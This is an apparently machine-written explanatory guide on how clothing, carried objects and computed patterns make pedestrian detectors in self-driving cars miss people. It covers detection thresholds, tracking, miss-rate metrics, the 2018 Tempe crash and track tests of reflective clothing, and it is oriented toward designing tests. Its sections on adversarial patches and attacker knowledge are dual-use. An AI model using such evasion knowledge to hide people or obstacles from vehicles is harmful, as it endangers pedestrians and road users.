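# Disguises that hide pedestrians from self-driving cars: how they work, how to test for them and which defences hold

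## How a car detects pedestrians, and what counts as a failure

A pedestrian detector is software that finds people in a camera image and draws a box around each one. Cars that brake or steer by camera usually depend on one, because the software that decides when to brake uses the boxes rather than the image. A disguise is anything a person wears, carries, pushes or stands behind, on purpose or not, that makes the detector more likely to miss them. It can be a bulky costume, a shopping trolley, or a printed pattern computed to cause a miss.

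When one part of the car misses a pedestrian, that person may not be in danger, because other parts may make up for the miss or the car may be far away and moving slowly. Anyone who runs or judges a test of disguises therefore has to know which part failed and for how long.

### From camera image to brakes

Detection starts with a single frame of video. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the first stages. The detector proposes many candidate boxes. For each box, it computes an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a class score for every kind of object it can recognise, such as pedestrian, car or stop sign. It multiplies objectness by the class score to get a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box whose confidence score is below a fixed detection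 threshold.

In an invented example, a woman in plain clothes stands at the kerb. Her box has an objectness of 0.95 and a pedestrian score of 0.95, which multiply to give a confidence score of 0.90. She puts on a disguise that lowers the objectness to 0.42 but leaves the pedestrian score unchanged, so the confidence score falls to 0.40. With the threshold at 0.50, the software drops her box and the later stages receive nothing about her from that frame, although a person watching the video would see her plainly. A threshold of 0.30 would keep her box, but it would also keep any poster or shadow that scored 0.35, and the car might brake for those. Testers should log the discarded boxes too, because scores of 0.49 and 0.02 are both recorded as misses, even though a slight change of light may be enough to raise the first above the threshold.

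Several surviving boxes often surround the same person, so the software removes duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression. It keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any other that overlaps it too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

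This step can discard the box around a real person. Suppose two friends stand close together, each in a box 50 pixels wide and equally tall, with one box 20 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes share a strip 30 pixels wide and cover 70 pixels between them, so their IoU is 0.43. A limit of 0.5 keeps both boxes, but a limit of 0.3 removes one. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) reports this effect in roadside lidar (laser ranging), where the software compares boxes seen from above. Raising the limit for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 lifted the system's overall accuracy score from 7.5 to 43.0 out of 100. Switching suppression off cut the score to 3.8 because the duplicates came back. These figures apply to that lidar system, but a camera detector with a strict limit can lose people in the same way, even when nobody is wearing a disguise.

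The tracker then links boxes over time into one moving object with a speed and a history. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the common design. The tracker uses an object's past positions to predict where its box should appear in the next frame. It assigns each new box to the prediction it overlaps best, then corrects the object's position and speed. To guard against the detector's mistakes, it opens a track only after a set number of consecutive detections and deletes it only after a set number of frames without a match. One recommended setting, for a camera taking 30 frames a second, is 6 frames to open and 60 to delete.

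Under that setting, scattered misses do not erase a person whom the car is already tracking. Jia and colleagues estimate that an attack would need to succeed in at least 98% of frames. At 98%, if each frame were independent, the chance of missing the person in every frame of a given run of 60 would be 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. Real misses cluster, because a disguise that works at one distance tends to work a frame later too, so the tracker offers less protection than this calculation suggests. Many trackers also delete a person after fewer missed frames. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list deletion after 6 frames for Baidu's Apollo and 5 for Autoware, two widely used driving systems, compared with 40 for a research tracker.

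A person who has no track yet is worse off. The tracker needs six detections in a row to start one. If a disguise hid its wearer in half of all frames, at random, that would take 126 frames on average. At 30 frames a second that is 4.2 seconds, in which a car at 30 km/h covers 35 metres. Without the disguise it would take 0.2 seconds. This delay will not show up in a test where the person is in full view from the start and disguised only later.

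Path prediction then extends each track a few seconds into the future. Finally, the planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Some newer systems merge these stages into one network, so a tester may have no boxes to inspect.

### Measuring how often a detector misses people

Someone must draw a box around each person by hand before misses can be counted. A detection normally counts as correct if its IoU with that box is at least 0.5. The miss rate is the fraction of people present who have no correct detection.

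It depends heavily on the threshold. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities containing 194,909 pedestrians, all more than 60 pixels tall. Four of the detectors show the range:

| Detector | Miss rate at threshold 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.50 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
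| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |

These were ordinary pedestrians. If a patterned shirt hides its wearer in 30% of frames in a trial, that figure means little unless the same person has also walked the same route in a plain shirt, past the same detector at the same threshold. The left-hand column is not a target, because at threshold 0 the detector reports every guess it makes, and a car that acted on them all could hardly move.

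Average precision (AP) is meant to reflect both sides of that trade-off. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of people found, or one minus the miss rate. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average AP over several kinds of object. Pedestrian research often uses the log-average miss rate instead, which averages the miss rate over nine settings, from one false box per hundred images to one per image.

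AP is better for comparing detectors than for studying disguises. A car runs at one confidence threshold, whereas AP sums over all of them. AP can also fall sharply when the detector still finds the person, as Cao and colleagues show. A printed pattern may split one good box into several fragments, none of which reaches an IoU of 0.5, or shrink it until it covers only the upper body. Both cases count as misses. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which a disguised person is missed, has the same problem when it uses the same overlap rule. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if no box touches the person, since they argue that a car would still slow down for a partly detected pedestrian.

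Jia and colleagues found that a slightly misplaced detection box can do more harm than a missing one. If a pattern erases the true box and produces a similar one a little to the side, the tracker matches it to the same object and calculates a false sideways speed. On 20 clips of driving video, manipulating an average of two or three frames was enough to pull a track off its object, while deleting the box for that long usually had no effect. These results come from engineered patterns and don't establish how a particular planner treats a partial box. A tester should count absent, shrunken and displaced boxes separately.

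All these scores also treat every miss alike. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual benchmark can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car, because it selects people by their height and visibility in the image. They propose scoring nearby people separately, and base the cutoff for "nearby" on the distance the car needs to stop. The cutoff is 22 metres at 30 km/h on a slippery road, allowing for 0.4 seconds of processing time, the car's length and a safety margin.

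In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) instead rate each error by how hard it would make the car brake or swerve. On two large driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. That range covers phantom objects as well as missed ones, and it depends on the thresholds chosen. Still, a miss rate alone is evidently a poor measure of danger. Kaul and colleagues do not present their measures as a replacement for tests in which the car reacts.

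### No detection, or the wrong label

A missed detection means that a person is in view but the detector reports no pedestrian box. The detector may report nothing, or a box with another label, such as bicycle or stop sign.

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner won't slow down for them unless another sensor picks them up. If it mislabels the pedestrian, the planner can still respond to an object in that place but may mispredict how it will move. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software labelled the victim an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, "with varying expectations of future travel path", according to a passage quoted in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025).

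A wrong label can also stop a car that should have kept going. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a floral print computed so that a detector would mistake it for a stop sign. One wearer never stopped the car in ten runs, although the driving software reported more stop signs than pedestrians. Two wearers walking along with the car, each with half of the print, stopped it in five of ten runs. The same flower without the computed pattern stopped it in three, and plain shirts in one. With ten runs per condition, the gap between five and three is too small to attribute to the pattern. The evidence for the wrong labels is much stronger, and they led to needless stops, not collisions.

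### Four levels of failure

Test reports use "failure" for events of very different weight. Four of them need separate columns in any record:

| Level | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frame | The detector reports no pedestrian box for a person in view in one image | Confidence scores, including those below the threshold |
| Lost track | The tracker deletes the person's track, or never opens one | Longest run of misses, and the distance at which it began |
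| No braking | The car does not brake, or brakes too late to stop in time | Time, speed and distance at the first brake command |
| Collision | The car hits the person or the test dummy | Speed at impact |

A failure at one level can cause a failure at the next, but often does not. Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs that carried published attack patterns, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car. The strongest attack hid the sign in 71% of frames. The car ran none of the signs, in ten runs at each of three speeds between 25 and 35 mph. Most of the misses happened when the sign was far away. With one of the weaker patterns, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the point where a car at 30 mph has to start braking, so the tracker did not lose track of it.

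Pedestrians fared worse in the same simulator. A car using the YOLOv3 detector hit a pedestrian wearing one published T-shirt pattern in none of ten runs at 25 mph and in eight of ten at 35 mph. Predicting a collision rate from the percentage of missed frames also requires the car's speed, the tracker's settings and the distance at which the misses occur.

A later failure can also happen without the earlier ones. A car can track a person perfectly but fail to brake because it predicts the wrong path for them, or it can brake and still hit them.

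### Who uses a disguise, and who gets hurt

Disguises fall into three kinds by origin. Accidental disguises are ordinary clothes and objects that make people hard to detect without their knowing it. Improvised disguises are deliberate but need no computing, such as crouching behind a bin or holding up a sheet of cardboard. Engineered disguises carry a pattern computed to fool a detector, which researchers call an adversarial patch if it is printed. Evasion means deliberately causing missed detections or wrong labels while a system is in use.

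Different motives put different people at risk. A privacy seeker may buy a patterned jacket to defeat surveillance cameras and then cross a road in it, mainly endangering themselves without having thought about cars. A prankster who wants to see a car stop or swerve also endangers passengers and following traffic. Someone who hides another person, or an obstacle, from an approaching car may intend serious harm, and the hidden person may not know. This attacker needs a particular result at a particular spot. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes such targeted attacks from untargeted ones, which cause some error without controlling its consequences, and rates targeted attacks as more effective.

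An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their motive. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Someone on a pavement facing a commercial car is normally close to the black-box end, and has to hope that a pattern made against one model also works against another, which is called transfer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues grade knowledge of the detector separately from knowledge of the car, since an attacker may have a copy of the detector without knowing how long the tracker waits.

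Testers should still include white-box trials, because these show the worst case. When testing a defence, they should use an adaptive attack, meaning one redesigned with knowledge of that defence. NIST notes that stronger attackers have repeatedly broken published defences that researchers had tested against weak attackers.

The real-world cases that NIST singles out concern face recognition, phishing pages and malware, so they don't show how often anyone attacks cars this way outside a laboratory. In the face recognition cases, people tried to fool identity checks with masks, wigs, pictures of somebody else and deepfakes. Much of this was improvised, which is a reason to begin a test programme with ordinary objects and crude concealment before turning to computed patterns.

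### Who is responsible for braking

The consequences of a missed detection depend on who is driving. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts a collision. The Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars* lists it under Level 0, the lowest level on the standard scale of automation, where the driver does all the driving. If AEB misses a pedestrian, the driver may still see them.

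At Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the driver remains fully responsible, according to *Levels of Automation* from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A disguise is then dangerous when the software misses the person and the driver has stopped paying attention. At Level 3, the car drives itself but can ask the driver to take over, which is little help if the software doesn't detect the problem. At Level 4, it needs no driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. NHTSA also states that even the most automated cars on sale to consumers require the driver's undivided attention, so driverless cars are mostly found in robotaxi fleets.

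A study or test usually covers only one of these arrangements, and sometimes none. Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured miss rates by running detectors on stored images, without a vehicle. Wang and colleagues measured collision rates in a simulation where the car drove itself on camera detections, with no driver to step in and no second kind of sensor to check those detections. An AEB test on a track uses a real car and real brakes, but it measures last-moment braking, not how a robotaxi approaches a crossing.

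## Testing people with strollers, bicycles and other objects

A test programme should start with ordinary objects, because people push and carry them every day. Even if a stroller, bicycle or shopping trolley hides only part of a person, it may change their shape enough that the detector's confidence score for them falls below the threshold, or that a box with another label replaces theirs.

### Why an object can cost a person their label

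The simplest effect is that the object covers the legs. Khoshkdahan and colleagues compared miss rates for pedestrians with hidden and visible joints. At a threshold of 0.25, averaged over eight detectors, the miss rate was 21.1 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. The leg joints are typically hidden when someone is behind a low, wide obstacle, and a stroller looks like this from the front. The difference varied greatly between detectors, and for a hidden knee it was about 7 points with Cascade R-CNN and about 33 with YOLOv12-X. Testers can't add the differences for separate joints together, because the study compared different people and someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee too.

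The detector may also merge the person and the object into a single shape. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows this happening between people in dense crowds, where the baseline detector's responses to neighbouring pedestrians tended to run together. If a person merges with an object, a test will probably count the person as missed. Suppose a man seen from the side fills a box 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the stroller in front of him adds 70 pixels of width. If the detector draws one box around both, that box covers 18,000 pixels, while his own covers 7,500. The IoU is 0.42, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so he counts as missed even though the car has a box in the right place. Whether the car treats him as a person then depends on the label of the shared box.

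If the detector produces separate boxes for the man and the stroller, it may discard one. Seen from the front, a stroller 50 pixels wide and 90 tall lies entirely inside the man's box, with an IoU of 0.6. Some detectors apply non-maximum suppression only within each class and would keep both boxes. Others apply it across classes, and would discard the man's box if his hidden legs have lowered his score to 0.55 and the stroller scores 0.60.

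More often, the adult's detection would suppress the stroller's, because adults are a common class. Ma, Peri and colleagues point out in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (2023, since updated to cover detectors up to 2026) that rare classes get lower scores on average, so common objects tend to suppress them. The person's detection is at greater risk when the object's class is also common, or when the person belongs to a rare class, like a child walking close beside an adult.

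People with strollers are harder to detect even before any boxes compete, because the detector learns what a pedestrian looks like from its training images and few of those show strollers. In nuScenes, a large public collection of driving recordings that Ma and colleagues use, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labelled examples as the rarest. Most of the people in it are ordinary adults, so a detector trained on such data has few examples of a person whose lower half is hidden by a stroller.

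### Miss rates for partly and heavily hidden people

In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) ran the YOLOv8x detector on KITTI, a set of street images recorded in Germany. The detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of those the dataset marks as largely hidden.

Ma and colleagues give miss rates for intermediate levels of visibility too, but for all kinds of object combined. The lidar detector CenterPoint missed about 4% of objects that were at least 80% visible, 7% at 60–80% visibility, 9% at 40–60%, and 16% below 40%. A detector that combined camera and lidar had almost identical rates.

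In both datasets, pedestrians were hidden by whatever happened to be in the way. A parked car hides someone until they step out from behind it, but a stroller stays in front of the person pushing it for the whole crossing. This can cause a delay if the tracker needs six detections in a row to open a track. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the track would open at about the 7th frame on average with a 3% miss rate, and at about the 21st with a 27% miss rate. At 30 frames a second, a car going 50 km/h would travel 6 to 7 metres further in the extra time. Because real misses cluster, these averages can hide a few very late detections.

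A supplier may answer that it trained its detector on artificially masked pedestrians. When Onyenweaku and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose by about 4 points out of 100 on KITTI's hard cases but did not improve on CityPersons, another set of street images. Evidence that such training works should therefore come from images unlike those in the training set.

### What the stroller scores measure

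The standard nuScenes benchmark does not score detectors on strollers. It also groups children, construction workers and police officers into one "pedestrian" class made up mostly of adults, so a detector can score well on pedestrians while detecting children poorly.

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) retrained existing detectors on all 18 classes to find weaknesses that the benchmark didn't show. CenterPoint's average precision was 0.1 out of 100 on both children and strollers. Ma and colleagues extended the work. CCF, a 2026 detector that uses camera and lidar, averaged 79.8 on common classes and 9.2 on rare ones. Distance did not explain the gap, since within 30 metres CCF scored 88.8 on adults and 8.1 on both children and strollers.

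Their own method, late fusion, runs separate camera and lidar detectors and combines the resulting boxes. It scored 57.0 over all classes, against 47.1 for CCF, and 29.2 on the rare ones. The per-class results show how uneven detectors can be:

| Class (AP, 0 to 100) | BEVFormer (camera) | DeepInteraction (camera and lidar) | CMT (camera and lidar) | Late fusion (camera and lidar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
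| Adult | 50.3 | 85.9 | 87.7 | 89.2 |
| Child | 3.9 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 32.1 |
| Stroller | 1.1 | 30.9 | 0.9 | 45.4 |
| Shopping trolleys, luggage, bins and similar | 29.1 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Bicycle | 41.9 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 77.3 |

DeepInteraction and CMT have almost the same overall score, 43.7 and 44.4, but one scores 30.9 on strollers and the other 0.9. An overall score doesn't show how well a detector handles a particular object, so a tester should ask for the results for each class.

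An AP of 0.1 does not mean that the detector missed 99.9% of strollers, because AP also falls when the detector labels other things as strollers. Ma and colleagues found that lidar detectors do this often and with high confidence. When finer labels were ignored, CenterPoint found 95.5% of the objects in the pedestrian group, although adults dominate that figure too. Ma and colleagues also replaced the camera detector in their system with perfect, hand-labelled boxes and left the lidar detector unchanged. The average for rare classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. Since their method discards any camera box without a lidar match, the lidar detector must already have been finding many of these objects but mislabelling them.

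The stroller score also measures detection of the stroller, and so of the baby in it. The adult pushing it has a separate box and counts under "adult". Measuring how much more often a detector misses that adult because of the stroller takes a controlled trial with and without the stroller. None of the studies above is such a trial, so testers should plan to run their own.

### Partial credit for near-miss labels

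Mistaking a child for an adult is less serious than mistaking the child for a traffic cone, and both are better than missing the child. Ordinary AP does not reflect these differences. Peri and colleagues therefore introduced a version that does, and Ma and colleagues use it to diagnose what kinds of mistakes a detector makes.

The method relies on the tree of classes in nuScenes. "Child" and "adult" are one step apart because both sit directly under "pedestrian", while "child" and "car" are two steps apart because they meet only at the top of the tree, under "object". To score the class "child", the method takes every box the detector gave that label and counts those on real children as correct. At level 0, which is ordinary AP, all other "child" boxes count as false alarms. At level 1, the method ignores "child" boxes on adults or other types of pedestrian. At level 2, it ignores "child"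 boxes on any other labelled object, so only duplicates and boxes on empty background count as false alarms.

With late fusion, the child score rises from 32.1 at level 0 to 44.7 at level 1 and 44.9 at level 2, so many of the false "child" labels were evidently on other people. The stroller score rises less, from 45.4 to 48.3 and then 48.6. The original CenterPoint scores 0.1 for both classes at every level.

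The method's "partial credit" applies only to false alarms. If a detector labels six of ten children "child" and three "adult", and misses one, the score for "child" still treats four of them as not found, at every level, even though nine have a box that the car could respond to. To measure how many people the car detected, a tester should calculate the share of people covered by a box of any class, and report it next to the share with the correct label.

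### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport accident investigators, gives as the probable cause that the operator was distracted by her phone and not watching the road. It also reconstructs what the software made of the woman:

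| Seconds before impact | Label | Sensor | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Lidar | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Lidar | Switches between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar | Stationary |
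| 2.5 | Bicycle | Lidar | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar | In the car's path |

The system detected her more than five seconds ahead and tracked her with no long gaps, but it kept changing her label. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it had no record of her moving sideways across the road. Instead, it used what an object of the new kind normally does, predicting that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so steadily, it might have predicted from her observed speed that she would cross, because the design allowed for that even away from crosswalks.

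Lidar produced every label in the table except the first, so the crash is poor evidence about camera detectors. The woman wore a dark coat and became visible on the car's forward camera only about two seconds before impact. The case does show that unstable labels can be dangerous even when detection works.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, it was too late for the car to stop within its own limits. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and the software capped braking at 7 m/s². Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

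19.3² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

At that speed, the car would cover about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds. The calculation is also too favourable to the system, because it assumes immediate full braking. The software limited the increase in deceleration to 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration cap and about 40 metres to stop.

Police put the car's average braking ability on that road at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 21 metres. In theory, the car could only just have stopped in time if it had braked immediately at full force. But the software was designed to delay emergency braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that second, it planned only a gradual slowdown, because it did not brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

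An earlier prediction would have helped more than stronger brakes. When the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. It could have stopped from that speed in about 42 metres, even within both braking limits.

Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes. The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which was switched off while Uber's system drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the others. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it does not show whether Volvo's system would have recognised a person pushing a bicycle.

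### Wheelchairs, umbrellas, loads and cardboard boxes

Evidence on other objects is thinner. *PMMA* (2026), which presents a dataset of people using wheelchairs, walkers and canes outdoors, notes that the widely used driving datasets mostly do not distinguish pedestrians with mobility aids from those without. Nobody can calculate a separate miss rate for wheelchair users from such data. Size cutoffs, such as the 60 pixels that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, may also leave more wheelchair users out of the results, because a seated person 1.3 metres tall falls below the cutoff at about three quarters of the distance at which a standing adult of 1.75 metres does.

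*Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) assembled a more specialised collection of photographs, mostly of traffic situations, that includes children and people with wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), a study of traffic lights rather than cars, describes an indoor dataset of over 17,000 images with separate classes for someone in a wheelchair and someone pushing another person in one. Its system detects people and mobility aids separately, then pairs them by how close they are. Labelling people and aids separately is also sensible in a test, because it shows whether the detector missed the person, the mobility aid or both.

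Testers have to estimate the effect of umbrellas and large loads from the body parts they cover. An umbrella mostly covers the head and shoulders, and the hidden-joint figures suggest that this reduces detection less than covering the legs. A large box carried at chest height covers the arms and may cover the hips. These are guesses that need testing, since an umbrella also changes the pedestrian's outline in a way that a hidden joint does not.

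The best-known improvised disguise comes from a military test that the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers trained a detection system on US Marines walking around in front of it, then challenged the Marines to approach it unnoticed. Two of them hid under a cardboard box and reached it. Others somersaulted, and one disguised himself as a small tree. The detector had learned what walking people look like, and people under a box look very different. The story is an anecdote without miss rates or a control group, and no car was involved, but it is still a good reason to put a cardboard box in the test set.

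### Building the test set

A useful test varies one thing at a time. Four settings matter most here:

| Setting | Suggested range |
|---|---|
| Object | Stroller, pushed bicycle, shopping trolley, suitcase, wheelchair, walker, umbrella, large carried box, cardboard box over the body |
| Share of body hidden | Under 20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, over 60%, with a note of which parts |
| Crossing angle | Straight across, diagonal, towards the car, away from the car |
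| Control | Same person and route without the object |

The bands for how much of the body is hidden match those in nuScenes, which makes results easier to compare. In a simulator, a tester can measure the hidden share exactly by rendering each scene a second time without the obstructing objects and comparing the two, as Onyenweaku and colleagues did. On a track, a tester can measure it almost as well by photographing the person from the car's camera position, at fixed marks, with and without the object. Hiding the lower 40% of the body and hiding the upper 40% should be separate trials.

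An object's effect depends on the viewing angle. A stroller covers the legs from the front, but from the side it sits next to the person and makes the combined shape wider. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the international test method for pedestrian braking, specifies that the pedestrian either crosses at right angles or walks along the road, so testers would have to add a diagonal approach. An empty-handed control matters here too, because people are harder to detect from the side even without an object. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

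These tests also need to control for posture. Pushing or carrying something bends the elbows, and in the same study people with a bent elbow had a miss rate 4.9 points lower than people with straight arms. If the control walker's arms hang straight, this difference may hide some of the missed detections that the object causes. A second control run, with the arms held as if pushing, separates the two effects. A run with the object alone is also useful because it shows which box and label the detector gives the object when no person is present.

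If a dummy replaces the person, both the dummy and the object must be realistic to every sensor on the car. *Evaluation of pedestrian targets for use in AEB testing* says dummies should have realistic properties for radar and infrared as well as for cameras. A flat picture of a stroller might be enough to test a camera-only detector, but it would make a test of the whole car meaningless.

Tests should also use the objects that people push and carry where the car will drive, because a detector's accuracy can vary with location. When Onyenweaku and colleagues tested a detector trained on KITTI on street scenes in Lagos, Nigeria, its accuracy score fell from 88 to 45. A detector trained on CityPersons scored 74 on the same images. The datasets differ in too many ways to name one cause, but good results on German streets clearly don't guarantee good results elsewhere.

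For every frame, the log should record the label and score of each box that overlaps the person, and whether the tracker kept the person's history when the label changed. A tester can then tell whether a stroller stops the system from detecting the person pushing it or only makes the system mislabel them. The tester can also spot label switching like that in Tempe before it leads to a late stop.

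## Testing clothing, lighting and position

Clothing can make a car miss a person without hiding any part of them from view, and some of the clothes that do this are meant to make people easier to see. The evidence comes from tests of automatic emergency braking on closed tracks, mostly at night. Night tests matter most because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened after dark, according to *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a study by the American motoring club AAA.

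### Track tests of reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore one of four outfits: all black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, or all white. The reflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks very bright from behind the headlights. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and 20 is the US federal recommendation. The cars used low beams for all twelve combinations of outfit and lighting, and high beams only for black clothing on an unlit road.

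The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary from the insurers' research institute behind the study, gives the average speed reduction with low beams. The Forester's figure was 100%, meaning that it stopped in time, in every condition except reflective strips at 10 lux, where it was 82%. The other two cars did much worse:

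| Outfit | CR-V, unlit | CR-V, 10 lux | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, unlit | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |

The strips had the clearest effect, because neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed for them at any light level. The CR-V's results on an unlit road can't show the effect of clothing, since the car did not slow for black either and no outfit could have made it do worse. Some of the odder results may be due to chance. The Forester's single collision made up 2% of its trials, which implies roughly 40 to 65 trials per car, or three to five for each condition. That is too few to conclude that the CR-V detects white clothing better at 10 lux than at 20.

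AAA tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years, also at 40 km/h, with five valid runs for each condition. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, made to the American Class 3 standard for road workers. At night, the cars used low beams on an unlit road. The table gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit the dummy:

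| Car | Day, ordinary | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

With ordinary clothing at night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs. In 2019, earlier versions of the same four models avoided it in none of 16 runs. High-visibility clothing hardly changed the overall result, but the Accord responded to the dummy in three runs with ordinary clothes and in none with the workwear. That difference could be due to chance. If clothing had no effect and the car responded in three of ten runs, all three would be with the same outfit one time in six.

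In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC announced the results of a night test of six cars: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in a shop-bought safety vest. When the dummy wore the standard reflective workwear of builders, police and rescue crews, almost all the cars recognised it far too late or not at all. All six recognised a child dummy in dark clothes, but almost every system failed when the child dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag.

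The CLA was the exception with the child, which it recognised even when the dummy ran out from behind a parked car. With the workwear, it warned late or braked only partly, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*. ADAC's announcement doesn't give the test speeds or the number of runs, so nobody can calculate failure rates from it. Still, a pattern seen in nearly all of six cars from different manufacturers is harder to attribute to chance than a result from five runs of one car.

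### Why reflective clothing might hide a person

The three studies measured how cars braked. None of them published the camera images or the detector's scores, so every explanation of the failures is partly a guess.

One possible explanation is overexposure: headlights may make the strips so bright that the camera records them as white patches and loses the detail around them. AAA's results give this some support. The Accord avoided the dummy in high-visibility clothing every time by day and never at night, so the colour and cut of the clothes cannot be the whole problem. But brightness alone does not explain why the CX-5 slowed by 53% to 62% for a jacket with a large reflective area and not at all for narrow strips.

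The strips may instead break up the person's outline. On a dark road, a detector could register a black-clad person wearing strips as several separate bright fragments. Human drivers are good at joining such fragments, and Kidd says in the IIHS summary that moving strips on the limbs help them recognise a walking person quickly. He conjectures that the same strips "probably confounded" the cars' sensors.

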